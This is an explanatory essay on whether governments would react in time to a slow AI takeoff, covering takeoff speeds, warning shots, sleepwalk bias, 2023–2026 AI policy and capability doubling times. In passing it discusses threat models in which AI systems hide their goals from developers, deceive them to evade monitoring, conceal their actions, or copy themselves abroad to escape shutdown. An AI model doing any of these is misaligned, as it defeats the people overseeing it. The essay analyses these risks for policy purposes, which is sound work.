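# Whether governments would react to a slow AI takeoff in time

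## What it means to react late, strongly and in time

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Many researchers who study the dangers of AI think people could permanently lose control of AI systems during a takeoff, and some think this could lead to human extinction. Governments have more power than anyone else to slow or stop a takeoff, since they can close data centres, license developers and sign treaties. It is unclear whether they would do so soon enough. This question arises mainly for a takeoff that lasts years, because one that lasts a few days would leave them almost no time to act.

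Suppose that warnings about AI accumulate for a decade. Scientists sign open letters, AI systems misbehave in ways that briefly make the news, a parliamentary committee writes a report, and governments do little. Then, within a year, governments pass emergency laws and agree on a treaty. Whether this averts the danger depends on how much time they had left, how forceful their measures were and what those measures targeted. People who argue about AI risk often confuse these three questions.

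### How slow is slow

In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the world over years, and powerful but not yet uncontrollable systems are in wide use along the way. A fast takeoff takes days or weeks. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* distinguishes takeoff speed from timelines. Timelines are about when transformative AI arrives, and takeoff speed is about how quickly the world changes after that, so someone can expect transformative AI next year and still expect a slow takeoff.

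Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), proposed the best-known test of slowness in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). As AI Impacts, a research group, quotes him, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At growth of 3 per cent a year, world output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. Christiano's slow path therefore includes several years of growth far faster than the world economy has ever known before output doubles in a single year. On the fast view, as he described it, growth goes from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without a period at 30 per cent.

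The word "slow" is therefore a bit misleading. AI Impacts compares Christiano's test with the older terms of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Much of what people now call slow is moderate on Bostrom's scale. Christiano's test also allows for a short takeoff, since the four-year doubling could end one December and the one-year doubling could begin the next January. It would then take five years, about one full term of a British parliament, to get from the start of the boom to an economy twice the size of the previous year's.

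World output can also be a poor measure of how far a takeoff has progressed. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that the AI-driven part of the economy can grow steadily for years before it shows up in the total. To use invented numbers, if AI accounted for a thousandth of world output and grew tenfold every year while the rest stood still, total output would rise by about 1 per cent in the first year, 9 per cent in the second and 82 per cent in the third. AI would have grown at the same rate throughout, but a finance ministry that watched only the total would have seen very little until the takeoff was nearly over.

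In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long expected a fast takeoff, went through Christiano's essay line by line. He mainly expected growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until everybody suddenly died, but one of his objections applies even if Christiano is right about the speed of takeoff. Christiano had written that incredibly powerful AI would arrive in a world where strange things were already happening and everyone was probably already alarmed. Yudkowsky replied that the world was alarmed about Covid-19 too, yet politicians did not even discuss the measures that seemed obvious to him. A slow takeoff gives governments a chance to notice something, but they may not respond as the person forecasting their alarm would.

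### Late, strong, in time

A late, strong reaction is forceful government action that follows a long period of inaction despite available warnings. Lateness depends on how long the warnings had been available. Strength depends on how much a government compels and how much loss it accepts. A moratorium that wipes out a year of an industry's revenue is strong, while a request for voluntary safety reports is weak. A reaction is in time if it still works when it takes effect, regardless of how late or strong it is. A government can therefore act twenty years late and still be in time, or respond within a month of the first clear warning and fail.

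Three invented cases show how these come apart.

A government can react early but weakly. For example, it might open an AI safety office in the same year that the first serious warnings appear. The office publishes guidelines and every large developer signs them, but nobody checks whether the developers comply. Fifteen years later, the guidelines are still in place, and an AI system that its operators cannot switch off runs the country's power grid.

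In another scenario, a government ignores warnings for twelve years. Then an AI system empties the accounts of a national bank, and within six weeks parliament closes every large data centre in the country. The reaction is late and strong but not in time, because the system had copied itself to machines abroad the previous spring. The same law would have worked a year earlier.

In the last, less obvious case, terrorists use a chatbot to design a pathogen, and a parliament that had ignored a decade of warnings immediately passes a law. It requires users to show a passport, bans exports, and sends offenders to prison for twenty years. This reaction is late, strong and in time, but it addresses the wrong danger. The gravest danger comes from models inside the developers' own laboratories that have learned to hide their goals. Three years are left to deal with these models, but the law doesn't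 cover the laboratories.

*Will there be warning shots?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, raises a similar concern and argues against waiting for a disaster to alert people to the danger. In its example, a terrorist uses AI to make a bioweapon, and the AI companies conclude that they must rush to build a better AI for pandemic defence. The page argues that such misdirection is to be expected, since an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt. The disaster that people get to learn from will therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system with different faults.

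### The point of no return

A government reacts in time if it acts before the point of no return, the moment after which no available government action could still prevent the catastrophe, whether or not anyone notices it. The idea owes much to Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. Kokotajlo advises watching for the day when people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it much. He thinks this could come years before any of the usual milestones, and it is earlier than the day people tend to picture as a takeover, when AIs hold political control and order humans about.

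He gives three examples. In one, a laboratory has a superhuman AI agent that is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, rival developers will soon have their own, and too little time remains to convince them of the danger. The conquest might still take years, but the outcome would already be settled. In another, many weaker AI systems have spread through the economy, capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques, and so much money depends on the boom that political opposition to any slowdown is too strong. In the third, AI is still unimpressive except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have so damaged public debate that there is no hope of getting governments to take the risk seriously.

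In the economic and persuasion examples, a state could still send engineers to turn off the machines, but it is no longer willing to. If unwillingness counted as a point of no return, any government that did not react would by definition have passed that point, which would partly settle in advance whether governments would react in time. It seems better to define the point of no return by what government action could achieve if taken, and to treat willingness separately. The separation is imperfect, because the spread of AI may reduce willingness and ability together.

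The point after which it is too late to react can pass unnoticed because nothing visible has to happen at that moment. For example, Lenton, Rockström and colleagues reported evidence in *Climate tipping points* (2019) that one sector of the West Antarctic ice sheet may already have begun an irreversible retreat. One model study suggests that the sector's collapse could cause the rest of the sheet to collapse too, which would raise the sea by about three metres over centuries to millennia. People may have lost the ability to prevent this some years ago, without any change to coastlines at the time.

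An AI system might also conceal what it is doing. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a system that could hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators. He argues that it would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to be caught, and that the first system to act would be one that could hide everything. This is conjecture, and it assumes a system with aims of its own and a fairly accurate idea of its chances. If that assumption holds, governments could infer very little from a quiet period about how much time they had.

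Kokotajlo also allows that control might be lost gradually over several years, and that this may have already begun. In that case there is no single deadline, and "in time" is a matter of degree, because each year of delay lowers the chance that a given measure works. A sharp deadline is easier to reason about and does little harm as long as we remember it is a simplification.

### Warning shots and windows

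A warning shot is an event, short of catastrophe, that makes a larger future danger credible to the public or to policymakers. *Preparing for a warning shot* uses the term more narrowly, for a public display of misalignment, which would leave out a disaster that people cause by misusing an obedient system. The essay notes that people making early arguments about AI safety often assumed there would be no meaningful warning shots, and that the prospect of a slow takeoff is one reason this assumption now looks weaker.

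One good objection to the idea of warning shots, from a comment in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, is that a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation. One person may call an incident a warning shot while another calls it a minor bug that the developers can easily patch, and the second person has a point, since by definition nothing terrible happened that time. An incident therefore becomes a warning shot only if enough people read it as one, and nobody can be sure on the day that they will. Yudkowsky makes a related point about scale using the attacks of 11 September 2001. A smaller attack did not have to come first, and if one had, with a small plane and a hundred dead, he would not have expected a tenth of the reaction.

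Even an event that everyone interprets correctly may change little. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build human-level AI, finds that a limited disaster has no decisive effect in its model unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for instance because regulators respond by imposing liability. Under some beliefs about rivals, the disaster speeds up the race instead of serving as the "Chernobyl moment" that many hope would bring the competitors together. This result comes from a model, not from observing governments, but it illustrates how a warning can convince people of a danger without giving them a reason to stop.

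A warning shot also has to come early enough. The window for action runs from the first evidence that could prompt a government to act to the point of no return. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), an analysis of which events might provoke an effective response, includes among its criteria that the event must come before the window for effective prevention closes. It also discusses how a severe pandemic that somebody made with the help of AI might overwhelm governments while hardly slowing AI development, so that they would spend the time they had left to act on the warning dealing with the pandemic.

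Reaction time is the time a government needs to recognise a danger, agree on a response, enact it and put it into effect. Lenton and colleagues put the reaction time for climate change at 30 years or more because they count until net zero emissions are achieved, which is long after a treaty is signed. They compare reaction time with the time left to intervene, and control is lost if the reaction time is longer.

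Finally, a policy window is a short period in which major policy change is politically possible. It depends on elections, headlines and who holds office, whereas the window for action depends on the technology and on what states can still do about it, so the two may not overlap. A scandal may make drastic laws possible for three months, before anyone knows what to put in them, and the next such chance may come after the point of no return. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* observes that when a crisis does open a policy window, the policies that pass are often those that were ready and looked easy.

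### Where to put the effort

People who want to reduce the risk have limited money and time, so where they should spend them depends on whether governments will react by themselves. If governments will, the effort should go into improving the reaction, and otherwise into causing one.

Matthew Barnett, in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), takes the former view. Many stories about AI catastrophe rest on what he calls the assumption of an inattentive humanity, which he thinks is false. He expects substantial regulation by default, so he urges people to work on making it thoughtful and well targeted. He worries about haste and cites as a precedent the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. The act banned people from getting around digital locks even where they infringed no copyright, and some critics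 say it discouraged cryptography research while doing little for copyright holders.

By contrast, *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* argues that it is quite plausible that no warning shot will produce an appropriate response, and concludes that the time to act is now. The disagreement is partly about what counts as appropriate. The paper calls for an immediate halt to the advance of general AI capabilities, so a licensing regime that Barnett might consider a success could be a failure by its standard. Barnett accepts that if alignment is hard enough, no normal amount of regulation would suffice, but he sees no strong evidence that it is that hard. The rest of the disagreement is about how governments behave, including whether pessimists suffer from what Stefan Schubert calls sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avert a predicted disaster.

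The choice between these positions can be a matter of degree. The chance of a good outcome can be treated as the product of three chances: that governments react strongly at all, that a strong reaction comes in time, and that a timely reaction is well aimed. With made-up values of 90, 50 and 20 per cent, the product is 9 per cent. Adding ten points to the chance of a reaction raises it to 10 per cent, while adding ten points to the chance of good aim raises it to 13.5. If the 90 and the 20 are swapped, so that governments probably won't react strongly but would probably aim well if they reacted in time, improving the chance of a reaction helps more. If timing is the weak factor, the most useful work is to shorten reaction time or delay the point of no return, rather than to campaign for a reaction or improve its contents.

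Waiting may even lead to better-targeted policy. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects some years to pass between the wide deployment of human-level AI and the arrival of superintelligence. He thinks serious policy on superintelligence will become both politically possible and reasonably well informed only in those years. He expects most detailed proposals written before then to miss their target, and would instead work on governments' capacity to understand AI and on softening its effects on jobs. But he also expects institutions in those years to be receptive to drastic measures, both prudent and disastrous, and so many wake-up calls to arrive at once that the important ones will be hard to pick out. He grants that a shock that finally moves legislators might come too late for the state to build the capacity it needs.

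## Why governments might react by themselves, and why they might not

Some people expect governments to ignore AI until it is too late. One argument holds that forecasts like this about human behaviour are usually too gloomy.

### Sleepwalk bias

Many ruling classes did a good deal to prevent the bloody workers' revolution that Karl Marx predicted, though he had not expected them to. Bismarck, for example, introduced social insurance in Germany partly to draw workers away from socialism.

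The philosopher Stefan Schubert uses Marx's prediction as an example of sleepwalk bias in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). His other examples include forecasts that the world would run out of resources and that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium. He thinks most of these problems could have ended in catastrophe without people's hard and clever work to prevent it, which the forecasters left out.

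He suggests two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. Anyone can extend a line on a chart of AI accidents, but a forecaster has to guess about elections, lobbying and the courts to predict what a parliament will do at each point.

The second cause is that people use predictions as warnings. In Schubert's terms, a prediction is what the speaker would bet on, and a warning is what the speaker thinks will happen unless somebody acts. "The river will flood the town unless we raise the banks" can be true even if the town stays dry. People often drop the "unless", which makes the warning look like an overly pessimistic prediction.

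People who warn of a disaster have a motive to leave out the condition "if nobody acts". Listeners know that somebody will probably act, so they worry more about a disaster that is likely despite everybody's efforts than about one that happens only if nobody does anything. If the alarm leads to enough work, the prediction turns out false because people believed it. Schubert notes that optimistic predictions can defeat themselves too. If people who worry about AI conclude that governments will deal with it, fewer of them will press governments to do so.

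Schubert calls the bias a *pro tanto* reason to worry less, meaning that other reasons may outweigh it. When a commenter compared his argument to the cartoonist Scott Adams's "law" that humanity finds a way to avoid any slow-moving disaster it can see coming, Schubert disagreed. He thinks people do sometimes sleepwalk into disasters, but less often than forecasters expect, and he grants that we may still be too optimistic about existential risk overall. He adds that people who study such risks have thought about them for a long time and may have corrected for the bias, or even overcorrected.

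The main objection to the argument is that nobody has a representative sample of predictions of disaster. Another commenter noted that testing whether such predictions are too pessimistic would require gathering a fair selection and seeing how they turned out. Schubert listed cases that came to mind, and a critic can easily make a different list. One reader offered the First World War, which followed a crisis of more than a month, and the *Titanic*, whose crew had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats but did not fill them. Schubert replied that it was unclear what these cases were meant to show. They are failures to act, but they count against his argument only if people at the time had predicted that somebody would act.

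His own examples have a similar weakness. A predicted disaster may fail to happen because people prevented it, because the danger was never real, or because they were lucky, and only prevention supports his argument. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war after several close calls, perhaps more because of luck than foresight. The problem is worse for human extinction, because nobody would be left to record a failure to prevent it. The argument is a good reason to ask anyone who predicts disaster what they assumed governments would do, but it doesn't tell us how much to adjust the forecast.

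### Barnett's case for expecting regulation

One of the stories Barnett criticises in his 2023 essay is by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher. In Hobbhahn's story, somebody uses an AI model to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, another model tries to escape from its data centre, and the public forgets each incident as quickly as it would an oil spill. Schubert had objected that people understand oil spills and don't expect one to lead to many more. Harm from a new, poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year would frighten them more.

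Barnett gives three reasons to expect a serious response. The first is that people think ahead and often rely on well-informed experts.

The second is that AI capabilities will rise continuously and noticeably over years, which gives people time to learn the risks of particular models and to demonstrate and study their failures. Barnett contrasts this with Yudkowsky's older scenario, in which a small team in a basement builds an AI that improves itself to overwhelming power within weeks or hours. Regulators would have had no reason to pay attention to that team, so it made sense in that scenario to assume that society would do nothing.

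His third reason is that people naturally care about AI safety, including about not being killed by AI, so nobody has to persuade them to adopt unusual values first.

Barnett applied his view to a hard case, deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only because it expects this to serve other goals later. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had told Barnett that he did not expect governments to adopt any system of tests that was robust to it. Barnett put the chance at 60 to 90 per cent that the United States would adopt safety regulations before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to run a model in a simulated world, for example, train a second model as a lie detector, or alter the model's internal weights until it was, in effect, drunk, and then question it. Barnett did not claim that any of these methods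 would be foolproof, so his forecast could come true even if a deceptive model passed every test.

If he is right, people who work on AI risk should set a higher bar for calling a problem neglected. He suggests that governments might miss a slow drift in the values of future AI systems.

Barnett's three reasons make it likely that people will be concerned, but their concern will lead to a lasting rule only if experts also agree on what to do and the rule survives the next election.

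### What became of the response of 2023

Recent events supported Barnett's view. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in May leading AI scientists signed a statement warning of extinction. Members of the 2023–2024 Congress introduced at least 150 bills related to AI. President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023. Two days later, on the day Barnett published his essay, the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. As he stressed, governments were reacting while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy.

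Much of the American response did not last. Biden's order had required leading developers to share safety test results with the federal government and had prompted the creation of the US AI Safety Institute, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He also directed his advisers to look for anything done under Biden's order that might obstruct the new policy, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the ban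 did not become law.

The Bletchley summit had mixed results. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, which planned to develop tests for deception before anyone had much evidence of it in real systems. This is probably the best support for Barnett's view that governments can think ahead. The institute still exists, now as the AI Security Institute. But the organisers renamed the summit the AI Action Summit for its Paris meeting in February 2025, and neither Britain nor the United States signed the final declaration. The science is also unfinished. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting of roughly 25 researchers, some from government safety institutes, and still calls detecting deception one of the harder problems in AI safety.

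The closest thing to the rule Barnett predicted is a state law, California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* lists these incidents, which include a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, except in a test meant to provoke this. The law therefore covers deception that a developer discovers, but developers decide how hard to look for it. An earlier version of the bill set no particular standards for developers' safety plans, according to a California Assembly analysis.

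Even the AI incidents of 2026 had not led to a binding federal law by early December. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes a voluntary accord between Trump and the heads of the large AI companies, and several bills in Congress with no clear consensus on what a final law would contain. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that most bills would need 60 votes in the Senate, and that Trump could veto them until January 2029.

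Barnett's claim that people naturally care about AI safety has held up best. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites an exit poll from that month's midterm elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But the question didn't separate AI from data centres. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026), so some of the concern was probably about electricity bills and land and water use.

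His claim about experts looks weaker, because well-informed people can accept the danger and still advise against rules. Dean Ball, a prominent sceptic of regulation who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years and regards AI-assisted bioweapons research as a real threat. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to impulses that start with the people, which would make waiting part of a government's job.

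None of this refutes a forecast that runs to 2035. *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, resolved to "no". In February 2026, the same page listed a question that closely matches Barnett's, on US rules for uncovering AI deception before 2035, at 82 per cent. In June 2026, 34 forecasters on Metaculus gave only 45 per cent to a stricter question with the same deadline, *Will global-catastrophic-risk-focused evaluation of certain AI systems by accredited bodies become mandatory*. These are small groups, but the gap suggests that a lot depends on what counts as a sensible requirement. Barnett was right that governments would notice early, but so far they have mostly used measures that a successor can cancel in a day or that companies can ignore.

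### Soares on warning shots

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), doubts that a bigger shock would help governments react. In early 2021, he advised people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. He had in mind a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens in ways that can make them more contagious or deadly.

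Soares thought a ban on gain-of-function research ought to be easy. Covid-19 had just killed millions of people, which made it an enormous warning shot about pandemics whatever its origin. In his view, only a few researchers wanted to do the work, and governments could stop much of it by withdrawing funding, since they often paid for it. By October 2022 there was nothing close to a global ban, and public money still supported the research. AI has far stronger economic interests behind it, and the argument that it will lead to catastrophe is more abstract. Soares concluded that governments that fail to stop gain-of-function research will also fail to deal with AI. He wrote that anyone who relies on a warning shot now has to explain why sensible advisers would be so much more influential in 2041 than they were in 2021.

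The best counterargument Kokotajlo had heard was that governments are large and disorderly, and can handle one problem well while botching an easier one. Covid-19 is only one example, so it might be reasonable to keep some hope, perhaps 10 per cent, that governments would behave sensibly about AI. Other readers cited cases where governments had acted sensibly or at least forcefully, such as the response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, the tracking of asteroids, and the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so a government that matched the best performance in history would still fall short.

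Kaj Sotala, another participant, recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had looked into successful bans and concluded that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons had turned out to be of limited military use, and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer had good substitutes. That suggests AI will be hard to restrict, because a great many people want it.

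But the same rule makes Soares's example puzzling, because on his account hardly anyone wanted gain-of-function research either. Something other than cost must have stopped the ban, perhaps a lack of effort or time. One reader asked what the effort to influence governments had consisted of. Another, who had followed the pandemic from Britain, came away thinking that policy was easy to influence and that too few people were trying. A third said that American campaigners expect to need six to ten years to get significant legislation passed, and Soares had allowed less than two. If six to ten years is normal, his test is weak evidence about whether governments eventually react, but it does suggest that their reaction time could use up most of a slow takeoff.

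The alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah had never counted on governments. They hoped that a warning shot would change how AI companies behave and bring more work on alignment. Thomas Larsen put the chance at roughly 80 per cent that, after a warning shot, the world would put more resources into alignment and be more cautious about capabilities. If that happened, he gave a 70 per cent chance that it would be enough, which makes 56 per cent overall.

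Eli Lifland, a forecaster, asked whether the AI safety community could use a warning shot to save a world that was otherwise heading for disaster. He gave a 50 per cent chance that the community would have a good plan ready, 35 per cent that it would have the influence to get the plan carried out, and 5 per cent that the plan would change the outcome. Multiplied together, these give a chance of success below 1 per cent. Larsen and Lifland both wrote quickly and asked somewhat different questions, but they disagree mainly about the last step. Larsen thought extra effort after a warning would probably solve the problem, while Lifland thought even a good plan, carried out, would probably not.

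### When more people can see the problem

A slow takeoff might also help by giving people many small warnings rather than one big one. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out in 2022 that in a fast takeoff the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today, so the people who already worry about it have to do most of the work. In a slow takeoff, many of the faults that would make a very powerful system dangerous appear first in weaker ones. Companies find these faults in their own products and hire people to fix them. Since many more people will join the work later, those who worry early should look for the parts of the problem that the latecomers would neglect.

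Shlegeris was writing about research, but the point also applies to politics. A minister who has heard for three years about AI agents lying to their users needs less persuading than one who has only read an open letter.

One reply was that companies fix the faults their customers can see. A company has a reason to change a news feed that optimises for clicks if users dislike it, but if the feed harms them in a way that nobody notices, nobody complains and the harm continues. The same may happen with AI systems trained to give answers that people rate highly, since this training also rewards them for hiding their mistakes. The danger might then be no more obvious at the end of a slow takeoff than at the start. Another participant answered that, over the previous five years, more people had come to worry about AI takeover simply because they had seen how capable the systems had become.

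That may be true, but Barnett's argument depends on more than visible capabilities. People can easily see that a model writes better software than last year's, but it is much harder to see whether it would deceive its developer. A government that notices only the improved capabilities may respond by subsidizing AI.

### Five conditions for sleepwalking

After readers had sent him counterexamples, Schubert added a list to his essay. He thinks people are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster if:

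1. It arrives too fast for them to react.
2. It is unclear whether it will happen, or the people who would have to act cannot easily observe it. His examples are the financial crisis of 2008 and, possibly, human-level AI.
3. They can observe it, but it is not salient enough to override more immediate concerns, especially for voters. His example is climate change.
4. Action requires them to overcome a conflict, as before the First World War, or free-riding, as with climate change, where each country gains if the others bear the cost.
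5. The problem is technically harder than they first thought.

Schubert suspects that forecasters predict about the same amount of sleepwalking everywhere, without distinguishing enough between situations where it is more and less likely. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 dangers a 50 per cent chance of being ignored. Of these, 70 are plain to see and cheap to fix, and governments ignore 7 of them. The other 30 are obscure and costly to fix, and governments ignore 24. The forecaster expected 50 failures and there were 31, so the forecast was too pessimistic overall. But it was far too optimistic about the obscure and costly dangers, where it implied only 15 failures. Sleepwalk bias could therefore be common, and people could still be underestimating how likely governments are to sleepwalk into an AI catastrophe.

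Schubert divides his conditions into two groups. Speed, poor visibility and, "in a way", low salience affect whether people observe the danger in time. Conflict and technical difficulty affect whether they can do anything once they have identified it. Speed arguably belongs in both groups, since a government might see a danger at once and still have no time to pass a law. The division is useful because both kinds of failure look like inaction from the outside but need different remedies. Better monitoring helps a government that cannot see the danger, but does little for one that sees it and fears that a rival will race ahead if it stops.

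Trust in experts also affects whether governments act on evidence of danger. The first evidence that an AI system is dangerous will often be a test result inside a company, and few legislators could interpret it, so they would have to take the experts' word. Legislators who trust the experts may pass a law against something no voter has noticed, while those who don't may dismiss even an obvious failure as a bug.

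How governments react also depends on which experts they trust. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Congress in 2023 that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". In 2024, according to the newsletter The Deep View, he came out against proposed legislation, and he later played down the risks he had described. A senator who relied on his advice would have been alarmed in 2023 and then told to hold off a year later.

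## Speed of onset and the time a government needs

The first of Schubert's conditions is speed. A government reacts in time only if its reaction time is no longer than the window for action. If the stages of the reaction follow one another, the timing condition is:

recognition + agreement + enactment + implementation ≤ window for action

A parliament gains little by passing a law in a week if the regulator then needs two years to hire people who can enforce it. People who argue about AI policy mostly discuss whether politicians would be frightened enough to pass a law, and leave out enforcement.

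### What lengthens each stage

Governments take longer to recognize a takeoff when the evidence is inside companies. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, acknowledges in a post that outside observers and policymakers find it hard to get a strong sense of how fast AI is progressing, because most research happens within the leading laboratories (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

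Even outsiders with unusual access learn of AI advances late. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, almost four months earlier, had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, so the delay probably did no harm this time. But a legislator could not have checked METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

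Agreement takes longer when more people can block a decision and when they have more to lose from it. A finance ministry worried about growth and a defence ministry worried about rivals abroad may both accept that AI is dangerous but disagree about what to do. Agreement also gets harder as more firms and voters depend on AI.

A bill may need committee hearings, votes in two chambers and a signature before it becomes law. If an election comes first, its supporters may have to start again.

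Implementation is easy to forget because most of it happens after the news coverage ends. Regulators have to write technical standards, recruit inspectors and defend the rules in court, and legislators usually give companies a grace period to comply.

### An illustrative example

Suppose, for illustration, that AI capability doubles five times between when the danger first becomes visible and when it is too late to act. By the end of that period, AI is 32 times as capable as it was at the start.

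One hypothetical government has nothing ready and needs 3 months to recognise the danger, 6 to agree on a response, 6 to enact it and 9 to implement it, or 24 months in total. Another has draft laws and trained inspectors ready. It also needs 3 months to recognise the danger, but only 4 to agree on a response, 2 to enact it and 3 to implement it, or 12 months in total.

| Capability doubles every | Window for action | Unprepared government (24 months) | Prepared government (12 months) |
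|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 35 months | in time, 11 months to spare | in time, 23 months to spare |
| 4 months | 20 months | 4 months late | in time, 8 months to spare |
| 3 months | 15 months | 9 months late | in time, 3 months to spare |
| 2 months | 10 months | 14 months late | 2 months late |

The unprepared government succeeds if capability takes at least 4.8 months to double, and the prepared one if it takes at least 2.4 months. Preparation therefore changes the outcome only when the doubling time is between 2.4 and 4.8 months.

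The example assumes that the government can see the danger as soon as it exists. If capability doubles every three months and a developer keeps the evidence to itself for the first four months, the government has 11 months left instead of 15, and even the prepared government would act too late.

The example also assumes that the point of no return lies at a fixed level of capability. That point might instead depend on how far AI has spread through the economy, or on whether a model has copied itself to machines abroad, in which case it could come after two doublings or ten. It further assumes that action by one government is enough. If several states have to act together, they can react only as fast as the slowest of them.

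A government could order a temporary freeze on training larger models while it works out a permanent law, so it is too pessimistic to assume that it does nothing useful until it has finished all four stages. With a doubling time of four months, a freeze that stopped progress for six months would extend the window from 20 months to 26, and the unprepared government would finish with two months to spare.

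### How fast capabilities double

The doubling times of seven, four and three months are close to published estimates for AI systems' time horizons. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled every 197 days since 2019 (about 6.5 months), every 131 days since 2023 (about 4.3 months) and every 89 days since 2024 (about 2.9 months). The unprepared government in the example would be in time at the first rate and late at the other two, so whether it acts in time depends on which years one extrapolates from.

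*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Five doublings at that rate take 18 months, which is enough time for the prepared government, which needs 12 months, but not for the unprepared one, which needs 24.

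These figures are less certain than they look. When METR revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the new figure was within the old one's margin of error. Its researchers had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model, ran from about 3 hours to 12. By May even the revised tasks could no longer measure the best models well, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update adds much longer tasks.

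The tasks are also more clearly defined than most work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can usually score the result. Models do worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. If an AI system would need good judgment to escape human control, time horizons may overstate how close it is to being able to do so.

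Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmarks with data from inside AI companies. Naam calculates that AI agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, as many as the example's whole window contains. A constant gap would only move the window to a later date. The window would get longer only if real capabilities doubled more slowly than benchmark results, and Naam argues that they do, because the gap has been widening.

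OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March. This suggests that the length of task they could do at a given, fairly low success rate doubled in less than seven months, unless researchers had started giving them easier work.

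The slow growth Naam describes is measured at an 80 per cent success rate, so what agents can sometimes do may be growing faster than what they can do reliably. Which growth rate matters depends on the danger. A company that wants to hand its research over to agents needs them to be reliable, while a hacker who can try again needs only an occasional success.

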